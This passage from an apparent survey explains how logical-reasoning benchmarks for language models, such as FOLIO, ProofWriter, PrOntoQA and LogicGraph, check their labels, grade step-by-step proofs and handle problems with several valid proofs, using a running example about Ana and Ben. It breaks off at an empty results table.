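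When a problem has several proofs, their premises can contradict each other. One proof that Ana is careful might first show that she is tall, using "Ana is tall or old" and "Ana is not old". Another might use "Ana is old" and "Old people are careful". Each proof is sound alone, but together their premises include both "Ana is old" and "Ana is not old". LogicGraph initially prevents such contradictions by using fresh symbols, but the language model that later names the symbols could call two of them "old". Wu and colleagues' joint consistency test would catch this. Their test that every conclusion follows from the premises depends on the consistency test, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

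### Proving that a statement is undetermined

A derivation can justify the labels "true" and "false", but "unknown" requires evidence that no derivation exists either way. A failed search for a proof is weak evidence of this, because the solver may have stopped too early or lacked an inference rule. FLD deletes a premise from the planted proof, which breaks that proof but does not by itself rule out another one.

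Countermodels settle the matter. A countermodel is a description of a possible world in which the whole theory is true and the statement in question is false. To show that a statement is undetermined, one needs a world where it is false and another where it is true. For "Ben is careful" in the original theory, without R4, these two will do:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | tall, patient, careful, reliable, calm | patient, calm |
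| World 2 | tall, patient, careful, reliable, calm | patient, calm, careful, reliable |

All three facts and all three rules hold in both worlds. Ben must be reliable in World 2 because R2 applies to him there. He is careful only in World 2, so the theory neither proves nor refutes "Ben is careful". Either world also shows that the theory is consistent, since a contradictory theory is true in no world. Adding R4 makes the theory contradictory, so no such table can be filled in.

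Juran and colleagues attach countermodels to every undetermined problem they generate. Each countermodel contains between 1 and 14 individuals, and a separate program checks it directly, without a solver. To test this checker, they damaged the countermodels of 540 problems. It detected every case in which they had removed or swapped the countermodels, and 538 of the 540 in which they had altered one. The other two altered countermodels were still valid.

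### Does the English match the logic?

All these checks apply to the formulas, not to the sentences a model is given. Most general rules in FLD×2 use "some", "somebody" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". In this style, R1 might become "Something that is tall is careful". The formula covers everything tall, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that at least one tall thing is careful, which leaves open whether Ana is. On that reading, the right answer to "Ana is reliable" is "unknown", and the gold label is wrong.

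Juran and colleagues saw signs of this reading when they gave two language models, at low reasoning effort, 763 FLD×2 problems whose answers were all "true" or "false". Almost all the wrong answers were "neutral". One reply included the objection that the text "does not state that every shadowed thing is unplanned". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 44 percent of the problems whose recorded proof used a general rule of this kind, and 77 percent of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 77 and 96 percent, respectively.

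These gaps don't show that the wording is to blame, because general rules may be harder to use however they are phrased. In November 2026, Juran and colleagues therefore reported a direct test. They took 161 problems whose recorded proof used such a rule and changed only the quantifier word, so that "Something that…" became "Everything that…". They posed each version three times to each model:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Gain in points (interval) |
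|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 66% | 7 (0 to 13) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 63% | 5 (−1 to 11) |

The gains point the same way, but one interval starts at zero and the other includes it, so the evidence is borderline for each model. Replies to identical prompts on different days also varied by as much as the gain, which is why the comparison uses only replies from the same day. Even if the effect is real, it accounts for only part of the difficulty, since both models still got more than a third of the reworded problems wrong, or very nearly so. (A later section covers the rest of the FLD×2 audit.)

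A faulty template repeats the same mistake throughout a dataset, but changing one word in the template fixes it. When people write the formulas, the errors are scattered and someone has to find each one. FOLIO, a widely used benchmark with formulas written by people, consists of short stories and conclusions to judge, each with a translation into first-order logic. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) report that two reviewers trained in logic checked FOLIO's validation set, which has 275 items (73 stories and 202 conclusions).

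The reviewers found wrong formulas in 117 items, or 42.5 percent. Of these, 29 were malformed and 88 were well-formed but meant something different from the English. A story counts as wrong if any one of its roughly six sentences is wrong, so the error rate per sentence is lower. Brunello and colleagues estimate it at about 18 percent, assuming one error per faulty story. Many of the errors are small. In one story, the premises use a symbol for "performs often in", while the conclusion uses a different symbol, "Perform". A solver treats these as unrelated properties, so nothing in the story is relevant to the conclusion.

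FOLIO's labels were more accurate than its formulas. When a solver was run on the original formulas, its results differed from 18 percent of the labels, but most of these mismatches came from faulty formulas, and Brunello and colleagues corrected only 17 labels, or 8.4 percent. Scoring only true-or-false answers therefore involves far less noise than grading formulas or using them to check proofs.

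Language models make such errors as well. MALLS is a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 wrote. People had supposedly checked its test set, but 42 of the first 100 items had wrong formulas. In one item, the sentence is that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula is the converse, that a vacation includes them if it is relaxing.

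Corrected references changed how models compared. Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate FOLIO's English into logic, using a supplied list of symbols:

| Model | Original FOLIO | Corrected FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% |

The three models score almost equally on the original data, but Gemma leads by about 13 points on the corrected data, so the annotation errors had hidden most of its advantage. The corrected version also supplied a cleaner list of symbols, which may have made the task easier, so fairer marking may not explain all of the gains.

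Some sentences have no single correct formula. The reviewers marked 17.8 percent of the FOLIO items as ambiguous. "Either … or" may or may not allow both, and "some pets" may mean one or at least two. "A child has a mother" could describe every child or one particular child. "Something" causes a similar problem in FLD×2.

Juran and colleagues ran a solver on the corrected FOLIO and found that the premises of three stories were still inconsistent as encoded, one of them only if different names must refer to different individuals. These stories account for 12 of the 202 conclusions. Checking only whether the premises entail the conclusion can't detect this problem, because contradictory premises entail everything. On the other 190 conclusions, the solver's answers matched 186 labels, and the remaining four needed unstated knowledge, such as that bees are animals.

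### Consistency in a model's answers

Once the theory is known to be consistent, a tester can check whether the model's answers are consistent too. If a model answers that Ana is careful and patient, and the text contains R2, the model should also answer that she is reliable. Accuracy averaged over separate queries doesn't show whether a model's answers about one theory are consistent with each other.

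Tafjord and colleagues trained ProofWriter models to list everything that follows from a theory, using theories with queries up to depth 3, and tested them on theories with queries up to depth 5. Under the closed-world reading, a model that wrote the whole list at once scored 94.5 on F1, which penalises both missing and wrong conclusions, but its list was exactly right for only 44.6 percent of the theories. A model that derived one conclusion at a time, adding each to the theory before looking for the next, got the full list right for 93.9 percent.

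Tafjord and colleagues also tested whether a model would confirm each step of its own proofs. After the model had written a complete proof, they gave it only the premises of each step and asked whether the conclusion followed. For a model trained to depth 3 and tested at depth 5 in a closed world, 27.4 percent of the proofs were correct, but only 13.8 percent were both correct and confirmed at every step. At depth 3, which the model had seen in training, it confirmed almost every correct proof. Because the model was nearly perfect on single-step questions, they link the failures to wrongly written intermediate conclusions in proofs that otherwise had the right facts and rules in the right arrangement.

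Other tests edit the theory and check whether the answer changes when it should. These tests showed that RoBERTa often still affirmed a conclusion after an essential sentence had been removed. The tester has to know how each edit affects the correct answer, and in logic even a small edit can change it. If "tall" were replaced with "lofty" only in F1, F1 would no longer match R1, and Ana could no longer be proved careful.

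*Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters. It applied two standard attack programs, which swap words for synonyms, to RuleTaker problems. Measured against the original answers, the programs fooled RoBERTa 81 and 84 percent of the time. When a solver recomputed the answers after the swaps, the figures fell to 22 and 10 percent. By the solver's standard, which treats "lofty" and "tall" as unrelated words, most of the apparent errors were correct answers to a changed problem.

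Their own program, LAVA, makes three kinds of edit and has a solver recompute the label each time:

- It can negate the query, which reverses the answer.
- It can delete sentences, with an effect that only the solver can determine.
- It can replace a fact with a rule that yields the same fact. In the running example, "Ana is tall" could become "If Ben is patient then Ana is tall". Ben is patient (F3), so the answer stays the same.

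In fewer than 2 percent of cases, the edits created a loop through negation, which left the problem without a usable label. Gaskell and colleagues counted these attacks as failures.

LAVA learns which edits are most likely to cause an error, and it fooled RoBERTa-large 28.6 percent of the time. Random edits of the same three kinds fooled it 10.4 percent of the time. The rate for random edits is the better guide to ordinary reliability, and it is still far above the error rate of about 1 percent on unedited problems. However, the edits were extensive, so some of the errors may have occurred because the theories looked unfamiliar.

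Juran and colleagues applied a stricter score to Qwen3-0.6B, a more recent but very small model that they had trained on several mixtures of logic problems. They built 201 groups of three related problems and gave credit only if the model answered all three correctly. A group based on the running example would contain "Ana is reliable", the same statement with F1 removed, and "Ana is not reliable" with F1 restored. The right answers, in order, are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Depending on the training mixture, the model got between 18 and 34 percent of the groups fully right. With every mixture, it tended to keep answering "entailment" after a necessary premise had been removed, as RoBERTa had six years earlier.

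## How is a model's written reasoning graded step by step?

Suppose a model responds to the query "Ana is reliable" as follows:

1. Ana is patient (F2) and patient people are calm (R3), so Ana is calm.
2. Ben is patient (F3) and tall people are careful (R1), so Ben is careful.
3. Ana is tall (F1) and patient (F2), so by R1 and R2 she is reliable.

It then correctly gives the final answer "true". Step 1 is valid but useless. Step 2 is invalid, because nothing in the theory makes Ben tall. Step 3 draws the right conclusion from the right premises but skips the intermediate conclusion "Ana is careful".

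Whether this counts as a correct proof depends on the grader. The benchmarks below use five different methods, and they disagree about this answer.

### Exact match with a gold graph

The simplest method compares the model's proof graph with the gold graph recorded in the dataset. Saha and colleagues used it for PRover and reported four measures. Node accuracy is the share of problems on which the model selected exactly the facts and rules in the gold graph, and edge accuracy is the share on which it selected exactly the gold graph's arrows. Proof accuracy requires the whole graph to match, and full accuracy also requires the right answer. If the dataset records several proofs, matching any one of them is enough. Tafjord and colleagues adopted full accuracy for ProofWriter, so every proof scores either 1 or 0.

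Comparing proof graphs takes very little computation and requires no judgement. But the model has to write its proof in a fixed notation, and the dataset has to list every valid proof, or a model that finds an unlisted one gets no credit. A program can list them all for theories as small as RuleTaker's, but the lists grow quickly as theories get larger.

Exact match scores a complete derivation with a harmless addition the same as nonsense. If a model wrote out the complete gold derivation and added "Ana is calm", its graph would contain R3 and score 0.

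This grading can also be too generous. To compare ProofWriter with PRover, Tafjord and colleagues ignored the intermediate conclusions, which PRover's graphs lack. A proof that wrongly concludes "Ana is green" from F1 and R1 therefore still matches if its other steps follow the gold proof. Errors of this kind probably explain why, in the test described earlier, ProofWriter often failed to confirm the steps of its own proofs that had been graded as correct.

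When a query has no proof, PRover's gold graph shows the shallowest branch of the failed search, so a model has to learn this convention as well as the logic. All uses of negation as failure share one node, so the graph doesn't record which statement lacked a proof.

### Parsing each sentence into logic

Saparov and He grade ordinary sentences instead of graphs. A program runs PrOntoQA's grammar in reverse to turn each sentence of the response into a formula, and then searches for a derivation of it from the theory and the earlier sentences. The prompt contains eight worked examples, which encourage the model to write in a style that the program can parse. A sentence that the program can't parse counts as wrong. The program then classifies each step in three ways:

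- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the inference rules that the gold proofs use, which here means modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger calculus. "Tall and patient people are reliable" would be an example, since it merges R1 and R2 into a new rule without mentioning Ana. Any other step is invalid. Merging rules is the only extra inference the program checks for, because Saparov and He found no others in the models' responses.
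- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of an inference rule, and non-atomic if it skips something.
- **Utility.** A step is misleading if its premises belong to the gold proof but its conclusion does not. Otherwise it is "correct", in a narrow sense of the word.

"Ana is calm" should count as misleading, because Saparov and He's own example of a misleading step, "Fae is a mammal", also relies on a rule that the gold proof doesn't use. Taken literally, though, the last definition exempts "Ana is calm", because one of its premises, R3, is not in the gold proof either. Only the step that leaves the gold proof is labeled misleading. If a further rule led from "calm" to "popular", the step to "Ana is popular" would not be misleading, since it starts from a statement outside the proof.

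A proof is correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the given premises to the query. Saparov and He define four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they accept:

| Version | Accepted steps |
|---|---|
| Strict | strictly valid, atomic and correct |
| "Skip" | the same, plus strictly valid steps that skip something |
| Broad | the same as strict, plus broadly valid steps |
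| Valid | any strictly or broadly valid step |

Only the steps on the path matter, so a correct proof can contain invalid steps. "Ben is careful" is invalid, but the path to "Ana is reliable" doesn't include it. This rule is lenient because models sometimes stray from the gold proof, make a mistake and then return to the proof, and a grader may reasonably reward the recovery. But it would also accept a response that asserts both "Ana is reliable" and "Ana is not reliable", because the program only checks that the right conclusion is among the sentences it could derive.

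The skip and valid versions have a bigger loophole. The program searches the whole theory for a derivation, including sentences the model never mentioned, and doesn't limit how much a step may skip. Under the published algorithm, a response containing only the true conclusion would therefore count as a correct proof.

Across 48 experiments by Saparov and He, mostly of 400 problems each, answer accuracy agreed poorly with strict proof accuracy and best with the valid version, which is the most permissive. They concluded that this version is the most appropriate and that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. Some of that agreement is built in, since the valid version can count a bare answer as a correct proof. The effect was probably small in the problems with invented words, where only 2.4 percent of the steps in five-step problems skipped anything. It may be larger with real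 concepts, where Saparov and He report that InstructGPT used its background knowledge to skip steps. The skip version doesn't distinguish those jumps from deductions that the model made but didn't write down.

Parsing takes little compute and is repeatable, but it works only on sentences that fit the grammar. PrOntoQA's rules have one condition each, so grading the running example would require a small extension that checks for a proof of each of R2's two conditions.

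### Extracting the steps with a language model

Models that reason at length don't keep to a small grammar. In LogiNumSynth, Liu and colleagues let the model reason in any way it likes and then ask for a summary with one line per step. For the running example, the ideal summary would be:

```
rule_1 & fact_1 => int_1: Ana is careful
rule_2 & int_1 & fact_2 => int_2: Ana is reliable
```

A text parser and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, each extract the steps from the model's written reasoning, and a program cross-references the two versions. For each step, the program then checks whether the cited facts and earlier conclusions satisfy the rule's conditions, and whether the conclusion is right. The process score is the share of gold conclusions that the graded model derived in steps that pass both checks.

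Step-by-step grading gives partial credit where exact match gives none. In one published case, a model got five of six steps right but miscalculated the last one, so its answer was wrong but its process score was 5/6. In another, a model wrote 26,047 where the right value was 25,913. The next step took the smaller of −69 and a number in the millions, so the error did not affect the final answer, which was right. The process score was 3/5 because the program withheld credit for the miscalculated step and for the last step, which relied on it.

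A third model left one fact out of a step's citation but still computed the correct value, 52, and then the correct final answer. Under the same rule, it lost credit for that step and for the one that depended on it, and scored 2/4.

Process scores therefore depend on how well a model follows the required format as well as how well it reasons. On the easiest dataset, Phi4-mini-reasoning answered 65 percent of the problems correctly but had a process accuracy of 5 percent. Numerical answers are hard to guess, so bad reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from summaries that don't follow the format.

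The process score also depends on the final answer, but Liu and colleagues describe how much differently in their main text and appendix. Under the main text's rule, a different route counts as correct if it reaches the right answer, so the sample answer about Ana would get full marks despite its invalid step. The appendix rule is stricter and requires every step of the alternative route to be correct. The published cases fit the appendix rule, since several responses with right answers have process scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

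Even under the strict rule, a mistake can lower the score more on a shorter route than on the gold route. DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for a two-step solution to a problem whose gold derivation has five steps. If it had miscalculated the second step, its answer would have been wrong and it would have scored 1/5, because only its first conclusion would have matched a gold one. The same mistake at the end of the gold route would have scored 4/5.

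### Translating each step for a solver

Because LogicGraph's problems have several proofs each, Wu and colleagues grade responses without comparing them to a reference. A language model separates the proofs in a response and translates each step into the notation of the theorem prover Prover9, with the cited premises as assumptions and the conclusion as the goal. Prover9 then runs two checks:

1. **Local.** The premises cited in each step entail its conclusion.
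2. **Global.** The given facts and rules that the proof uses entail the query.

Translation is easier here than with arbitrary text because the prompt includes the formulas for the problem's sentences. Without those formulas, it can be much less reliable, as in the FOLIO test described earlier. Grading each step also takes a language model call and a solver run, and Wu and colleagues list the computation required among the method's limitations.

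Prover9 tests only whether a step's conclusion follows from the cited premises, regardless of how many inferences that takes. Step 3 of the sample answer passes because F1, F2, R1 and R2 entail "Ana is reliable". A response that cited every sentence in the theory and concluded the query in a single step would also pass both checks, at least if the translator kept the citations as written. This would work on every problem, since every LogicGraph query follows from its theory. The prompt discourages such responses by asking for step-by-step proofs, but the two checks alone would not reject them.

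For proofs by contradiction, the translator is similarly instructed to leave out the temporary assumption and have Prover9 test the conclusion directly, so Prover9 does not check the contradiction itself.

The translation can also repair a faulty step or damage a sound one. Suppose step 3 had cited R2 but not R1. A faithful translation would fail, because F1, F2 and R2 do not imply that Ana is careful. If the translator added R1, the step would become valid. A translator could also make a valid step fail by omitting a cited premise or dropping a "not". Wu and colleagues instruct the translator to include only the premises that the step uses and to copy the formulas of earlier conclusions unchanged. These instructions reduce the risk, but a language model may not always follow them.

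### Checking formal proofs with some tolerance

Translation is unnecessary if the model writes its proof in a formal language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) takes this approach in its benchmark, ProofGrid. Most of the problems are abstract formulas, with letters in place of statements like "Ana is tall". In many tasks, the model writes its proof in NDL, a small natural deduction language described in full in the prompt. A typical line is "B BY mp on premise-1, A", which means that B follows by modus ponens from premise 1 and A.

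A program can check such a proof exactly, but this also penalizes trivial slips. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound proof strategy in English and then failed on an early line of the formal version. It had grouped "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", but NDL groups it as "p and (q and r)", so extracting the left half gave p instead of the "p and q" the model had written.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a second checker that repairs or ignores slips like this one and keeps checking. It fixes missing brackets and stray semicolons, treats "not not p" as p and "A and B" as "B and A", and accepts a step that names the rule for extracting the left half of a conjunction when it needed the right half. It stops at the first substantive failure, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from what the proof has established so far, or a rule for "and" applied to an "or" statement. The checker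 is meant to remain sound, passing a proof only if its inferences are valid once the slips are set aside.

On 400 fairly easy proof-writing problems, the tolerant checker raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across 24 models:

| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
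| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The weakest models gained little from the tolerant checker because they rarely had a sound plan, and the strongest gained little because they made few slips. The choice of checker also affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini score about the same under the strict checker, but o4-mini is 11 points ahead under the tolerant one.

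Arkoudas and Batzoglou report both scores, and which is fairer depends on what the test is for. They point out that even a brilliant logician would make some errors in an unfamiliar notation, which favours the more tolerant score. But they also note that NDL takes only a few pages to describe, resembles languages that models have seen in enormous quantities, and comes with examples in the prompt. On this view, failing to follow NDL's rules matters, even if it isn't a failure of logic.

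For proofs that still fail, the checker records the type of the first error. There are six types:

- syntax too garbled to repair
- use of a statement that the proof hasn't established
- a rule applied to statements of the wrong form
- an assumption that isn't a proper formula
- a conclusion other than the one required
- a name that the proof never defined

The grading counts only the first error in each proof, so the tallies show where proofs first go wrong but not how many errors they contain.

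This kind of tolerance takes a lot of manual work because the designers have to anticipate each harmless error. It also makes scores from different versions of a checker hard to compare. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Arkoudas and Batzoglou repaired only syntax errors and predicted that accuracy would rise once the checker could handle other minor errors.

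### The sample answer under all five methods

The verdicts below on the answer about Ana assume that PrOntoQA's program can handle rules with two conditions, that the scoring in LogiNumSynth's appendix extends to true-or-false properties, and that the model wrote the same steps in whatever format each grader needs.

| Method | 1. Ana is calm | 2. Ben is careful | 3. Ana is reliable | Whole proof |
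|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (PRover, ProofWriter) | adds R3 | adds F3 | uses the right facts and rules | wrong |
| Parsing (PrOntoQA) | valid, atomic, misleading | invalid | valid, non-atomic, correct | wrong by strict and broad, right by skip and valid |
| Extraction (LogiNumSynth) | passes, but is not a gold step | fails | fails | 0 of 2 gold steps |
| Translation and solver (LogicGraph) | valid | invalid | valid | wrong |
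| Tolerant checker (ProofGrid) | valid | first error | not reached | wrong |

LogiNumSynth's grader rejects step 3 because R2 requires a careful person, and no earlier line establishes that Ana is careful. ProofGrid's checker stops at step 2 because the model applies modus ponens to "if Ben is tall, he is careful" and "Ben is patient", which don't have the form that rule requires.

Most of the methods reject the proof, but for different reasons, so the repair needed depends on the method. Deleting step 2 would be enough for LogicGraph. It would not change the result under LogiNumSynth, which requires step 3 to be split in two. That split would also be enough for PrOntoQA's strict version, even with "Ben is careful" still in place. With both repairs (and, for ProofGrid, an extra line that joins "careful" and "patient"), only exact match would still reject the proof, because of "Ana is calm".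 Proof accuracies from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the grading rules match.

### How often do the graders get it right?

Exact match and formal checkers apply their rules without error, barring bugs, so the main question about them is whether the rules are the right ones. Methods that rely on a language model can also misapply their own rules. Wu and colleagues measured how often several graders agreed with human experts on LogicGraph proofs. They compared their own method with the common alternative of asking a language model to judge the proof directly:

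| Grader | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking, as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

Only the judges could see reference solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does far better as a translator than as a judge, so the translators' advantage comes from the division of labour and not from a stronger model. Wu and colleagues don't state how many proofs the experts graded, so the margin of error is unknown, and the annotators they describe are four of the co-authors. The judges are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

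With 98.8 percent agreement per step, the grader is less reliable on long proofs. If errors are independent, it grades every step correctly in about 95 percent of four-step proofs, which is close to the reported figure for whole proofs, but in about 79 percent of twenty-step proofs.

The judges rejected some valid steps and accepted some invalid ones. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined two alternatives, concluding that there was no infection because at least one of two things was true and each ruled out infection. Prover9 accepted the step. In another example, QwQ-32B concluded that something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, without citing the rule that connects these properties. The judges accepted the step, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves, but Prover9 rejected it.

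The second verdict is an error only if a step has to cite all its premises. The missing rule was in the theory, and PrOntoQA's program would have accepted a step with the same gap because it can use any sentence in the theory. Some of the disagreement between judges and experts may therefore reflect an unstated convention rather than a failure to follow the logic. Telling the judge whether uncited premises are allowed might reduce the disagreement.

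Presenting inferences one at a time may also help. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often use an inference in their own proofs, then reject it when it is presented alone.

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. When a step fails in LogicGraph, a language model describes the error. In one published example, a proof showed that a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, then used a rule about summer to conclude that the team completes its study. Prover9 correctly rejected this step because it doesn't cover spring. The explanation correctly identified an insufficient premise, but it also stated that step 1 was missing from the context, even though the response included it. The agreement figures cover only the verdicts, so they don't show whether the published counts of error types are accurate.

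The 2025 version of ProofGrid has a similar limitation. In one task, models must judge whether each of 300 formal proofs is correct and, if not, identify the first error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give full credit for recognising that a proof is wrong, whatever error the model names, and they found on manual review that some of the named errors were spurious. Scores on this task may therefore overstate how well models can locate the first error.

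## What happens when a problem has more than one valid proof?

Suppose the running theory gains one more rule, in place of the contradictory R4 used earlier:

- R4: Calm and tall people are reliable.

"Ana is reliable" now has two proofs. The original one derives that she is careful (F1, R1) and then reliable (F2, R2). The new one derives that she is calm (F2, R3) and then reliable (F1, R4). Both are valid and take two steps. An exact-match grader that holds only the original gold graph gives the new proof a score of 0, because that proof uses R3 and R4 instead of R1 and R2.

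The gold graph also becomes a poor guide to what the answer depends on. In the original theory, deleting R1 left no proof of "Ana is reliable". With R4 in place, the statement stays true without R1, because the proof through "calm" doesn't use that rule. A tester who took the expected answers from the gold graph would count a correct "true" as an error.

### Different premises or a different order

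The two proofs about Ana use different sets of premises. A minimal premise set is a set of given facts and rules that proves the query but stops proving it if any member is removed. "Ana is reliable" has two, {F1, F2, R1, R2} and {F1, F2, R3, R4}. Both contain F1 and F2, so every proof needs those facts, but no single rule is necessary.

A problem can also have many proofs that all use the same premises. Juran and colleagues give the example of a fact a and five implications, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, with f as the query. If modus ponens is the only inference rule, there is one proof, which derives b, c, d, e and f in turn. If the solver can also use hypothetical syllogism, which derives a → c from a → b and b → c, it can begin anywhere in the chain. For example, it could first derive a → f from the five implications and use a only in the last step.

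The number of proofs follows from counting bracketings. Write the six premises in a row. Each step merges two neighbouring stretches of the row into one, so a proof corresponds to a way of putting brackets around the row, two parts at a time. Let B(n) be the number of ways to bracket n premises, with B(1) = 1. The last step joins a left part of k premises to a right part of n − k, and the bracketing of one part doesn't restrict the other:

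B(n) = B(1)B(n−1) + B(2)B(n−2) + … + B(n−1)B(1)

This gives B(2) = 1, B(3) = 2, B(4) = 5 and B(5) = 14. For six premises,

B(6) = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42.

These are the Catalan numbers, which grow quickly. A chain of ten implications has 16,796 proofs. All 42 proofs of f take five steps and use all six premises, but no step occurs in all of them.

Logic determines which premises entail the query, so any complete calculus gives the same minimal premise sets. The number of orders, however, depends on the inference rules, and without hypothetical syllogism only one of the 42 proofs remains. In the FLD×2 problems that Juran and colleagues could analyse, the premises of the recorded proof were always the only minimal premise set, yet the average number of minimal proofs (those with no superfluous step) rose from 1.02 at a stated length of one to 3.56 at five.

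### Three remedies

A generator can avoid the difficulty by producing only problems with a unique proof, as PrOntoQA does by giving each concept a single supertype. But the proof is unique only if every step uses modus ponens. A five-step PrOntoQA problem has the same structure as the chain from a to f, with one fact and five rules in a row, so it also has 42 proofs if rules can be chained together. Models do sometimes chain rules, for example by deriving "Every cat is a mammal" from the rules about cats and carnivores. Saparov and He's strict version of proof accuracy rejects such steps. Even with a unique gold proof, the designer has to decide whether to accept proofs that combine the rules in a different order.

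ProofWriter instead stores every proof and accepts a match with any of them. This requires small theories, because the number of proofs grows quickly. If a rule has two conditions and each can be derived in ten ways, its conclusion has 100 proofs, and a rule that uses this conclusion may multiply the number again. A theory of about 25 sentences can therefore yield over 3,000 proofs of a single query. For training, Tafjord and colleagues show the model one proof per question, picked at random from the shortest.

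With a complete list, researchers can also ask a model for all the proofs. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, extended the PRover model to do this and measured precision (the share of predicted proofs that match a recorded one) and recall (the share of recorded proofs that the model found). Taking the three highest-ranked proofs from a version of PRover gave 86.7 percent recall but only 33.3 percent precision, because nearly all questions have fewer than three proofs and the extra ones were wrong. Their best model builds each proof with the earlier ones as input and stops when it produces an empty graph. It scored about 89 percent on both measures.

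That recall is less impressive than it looks. Saha and colleagues calculated that a model writing exactly one correct proof per question would reach 92 percent recall, because 87 percent of the questions have only one proof. To test whether a model can find every proof, a benchmark needs problems where giving a single proof results in low recall.

The third remedy is to check whether each step follows, without comparing the proof to a reference. A solver accepts either proof about Ana, even if neither was listed in advance. But a validity check can't show how many proofs a model missed, so a benchmark that measures coverage still needs a list of valid proofs.

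Training data may not need a remedy. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on problems with several minimal proofs, mostly three or more, and compared it with the same model trained on single-proof problems whose shortest proofs were equally long. Their accuracy at telling entailment from contradiction differed on only two of eight tests, by at most three points, and each model did better on one of the two. The alternative proofs of each problem were reorderings of the same premises, so the experiment doesn't show whether proofs from different sets of premises would matter more.

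### Does ProofWriter have one proof per question or thousands?

LogicGraph's dataset comparison lists both ProofWriter and RuleTaker as having one path per problem, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 3,000. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they counted. They may have counted only the proof that a user of the dataset would normally take as the reference.

The typical question does have one proof. In the RuleTaker data with queries up to depth 5, Saha and colleagues found a single proof for 87 percent of questions and at most three for 98 percent. Questions with thousands of proofs are therefore rare extremes. Multiple proofs become more common with depth: 7 percent of depth-0 questions have them, and 23 percent of depth-5 questions. (A depth-0 question has a second proof when its answer is stated as a fact and also follows from a rule.)

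Different definitions could explain part of the gap. LogicGraph counts minimal premise sets, and ProofWriter counts proof graphs. The number of graphs can be larger, because two graphs may use the same premises, or one may use all the premises of another and some more. But proofs like the two about Ana are distinct under either definition, so "1" is wrong as a range for the whole dataset and is best read as the usual case.

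### How LogicGraph measures coverage

Wu and colleagues built LogicGraph, the benchmark with several planted proofs per problem, to test whether a model can find all the ways to reach a conclusion. They define a route by its premises. A set S of given premises is a "minimal support" for a goal G if S entails G and no smaller part of S does:

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every proper subset S′ of S.

This is the same as a minimal premise set. By this definition, the chain from a to f has one route and "Ana is reliable" has two.

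In one published problem, the query is whether a research team completes its study of drought-resistant wheat. The problem's 17 rules and 3 facts allow four routes to the answer, including two that have no premise in common. In one of these, the team does its fieldwork in spring or summer. Spring fieldwork leads to a completed study because the team has advanced sensors, and another rule gives the same result for summer. In the other, the team has not violated its ethical guidelines, so it follows them and therefore does not publish preliminary findings. Under the rules, it would publish them if it did not complete the study, so it completes the study.

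The benchmark contains 900 problems in three equal tiers: Small (2 to 4 proof routes), Medium (5 to 7) and Large (8 to 19). The number of routes is almost uncorrelated with their average length (correlation 0.06), so proof length alone does not explain why the Large problems are harder.

Recall is meaningful only if the list of routes is complete. Juran and colleagues checked the lists independently with a solver that enumerates minimal premise sets. Every listed route was minimal, and the lists for all Small and Medium problems were complete. Within its limit of two minutes per problem, the solver could prove the list complete for only 24 percent of the Large problems. No Large problem has a premise that every route needs.

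The prompt asks for "all distinct and valid proof paths", and Wu and colleagues report six measures:

- **Success rate:** the share of problems with at least one valid proof.
- **Precision:** the share of the written proofs that are valid.
- **Shortest-path rate:** how often the model finds a proof with the fewest steps.
- **Solution recall:** the share of the listed routes that the model found.
- **Family recall:** the share of families found, where a family is a group of related routes.
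- **Originality:** a score that gives more credit for routes few other models found.

Wu and colleagues define a family of routes in two ways. In the main text, routes in a family must have the same set of inference steps, but in an appendix they need only share some. The published examples fit the looser definition, since routes in one family often reach the same last step in different ways. Under that definition, the two proofs about Ana belong to separate families. If the theory also stated that Ana is trained and that trained people are careful, the new route would join the first family because it also ends with R2.

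A model's originality score depends on which other models it is compared with. In a published example with four models, a proof route earned 1/4 if all four found it and 1 if only one did. Adding a fifth model could lower the other four models' scores even if their answers stayed the same.

### What the models found

Finding one proof turned out to be much easier than finding all of them. The table gives averages over the 900 problems for some of the 16 model configurations tested:

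| Model | At least one valid proof | Written proofs that are valid | Listed routes found | Families found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
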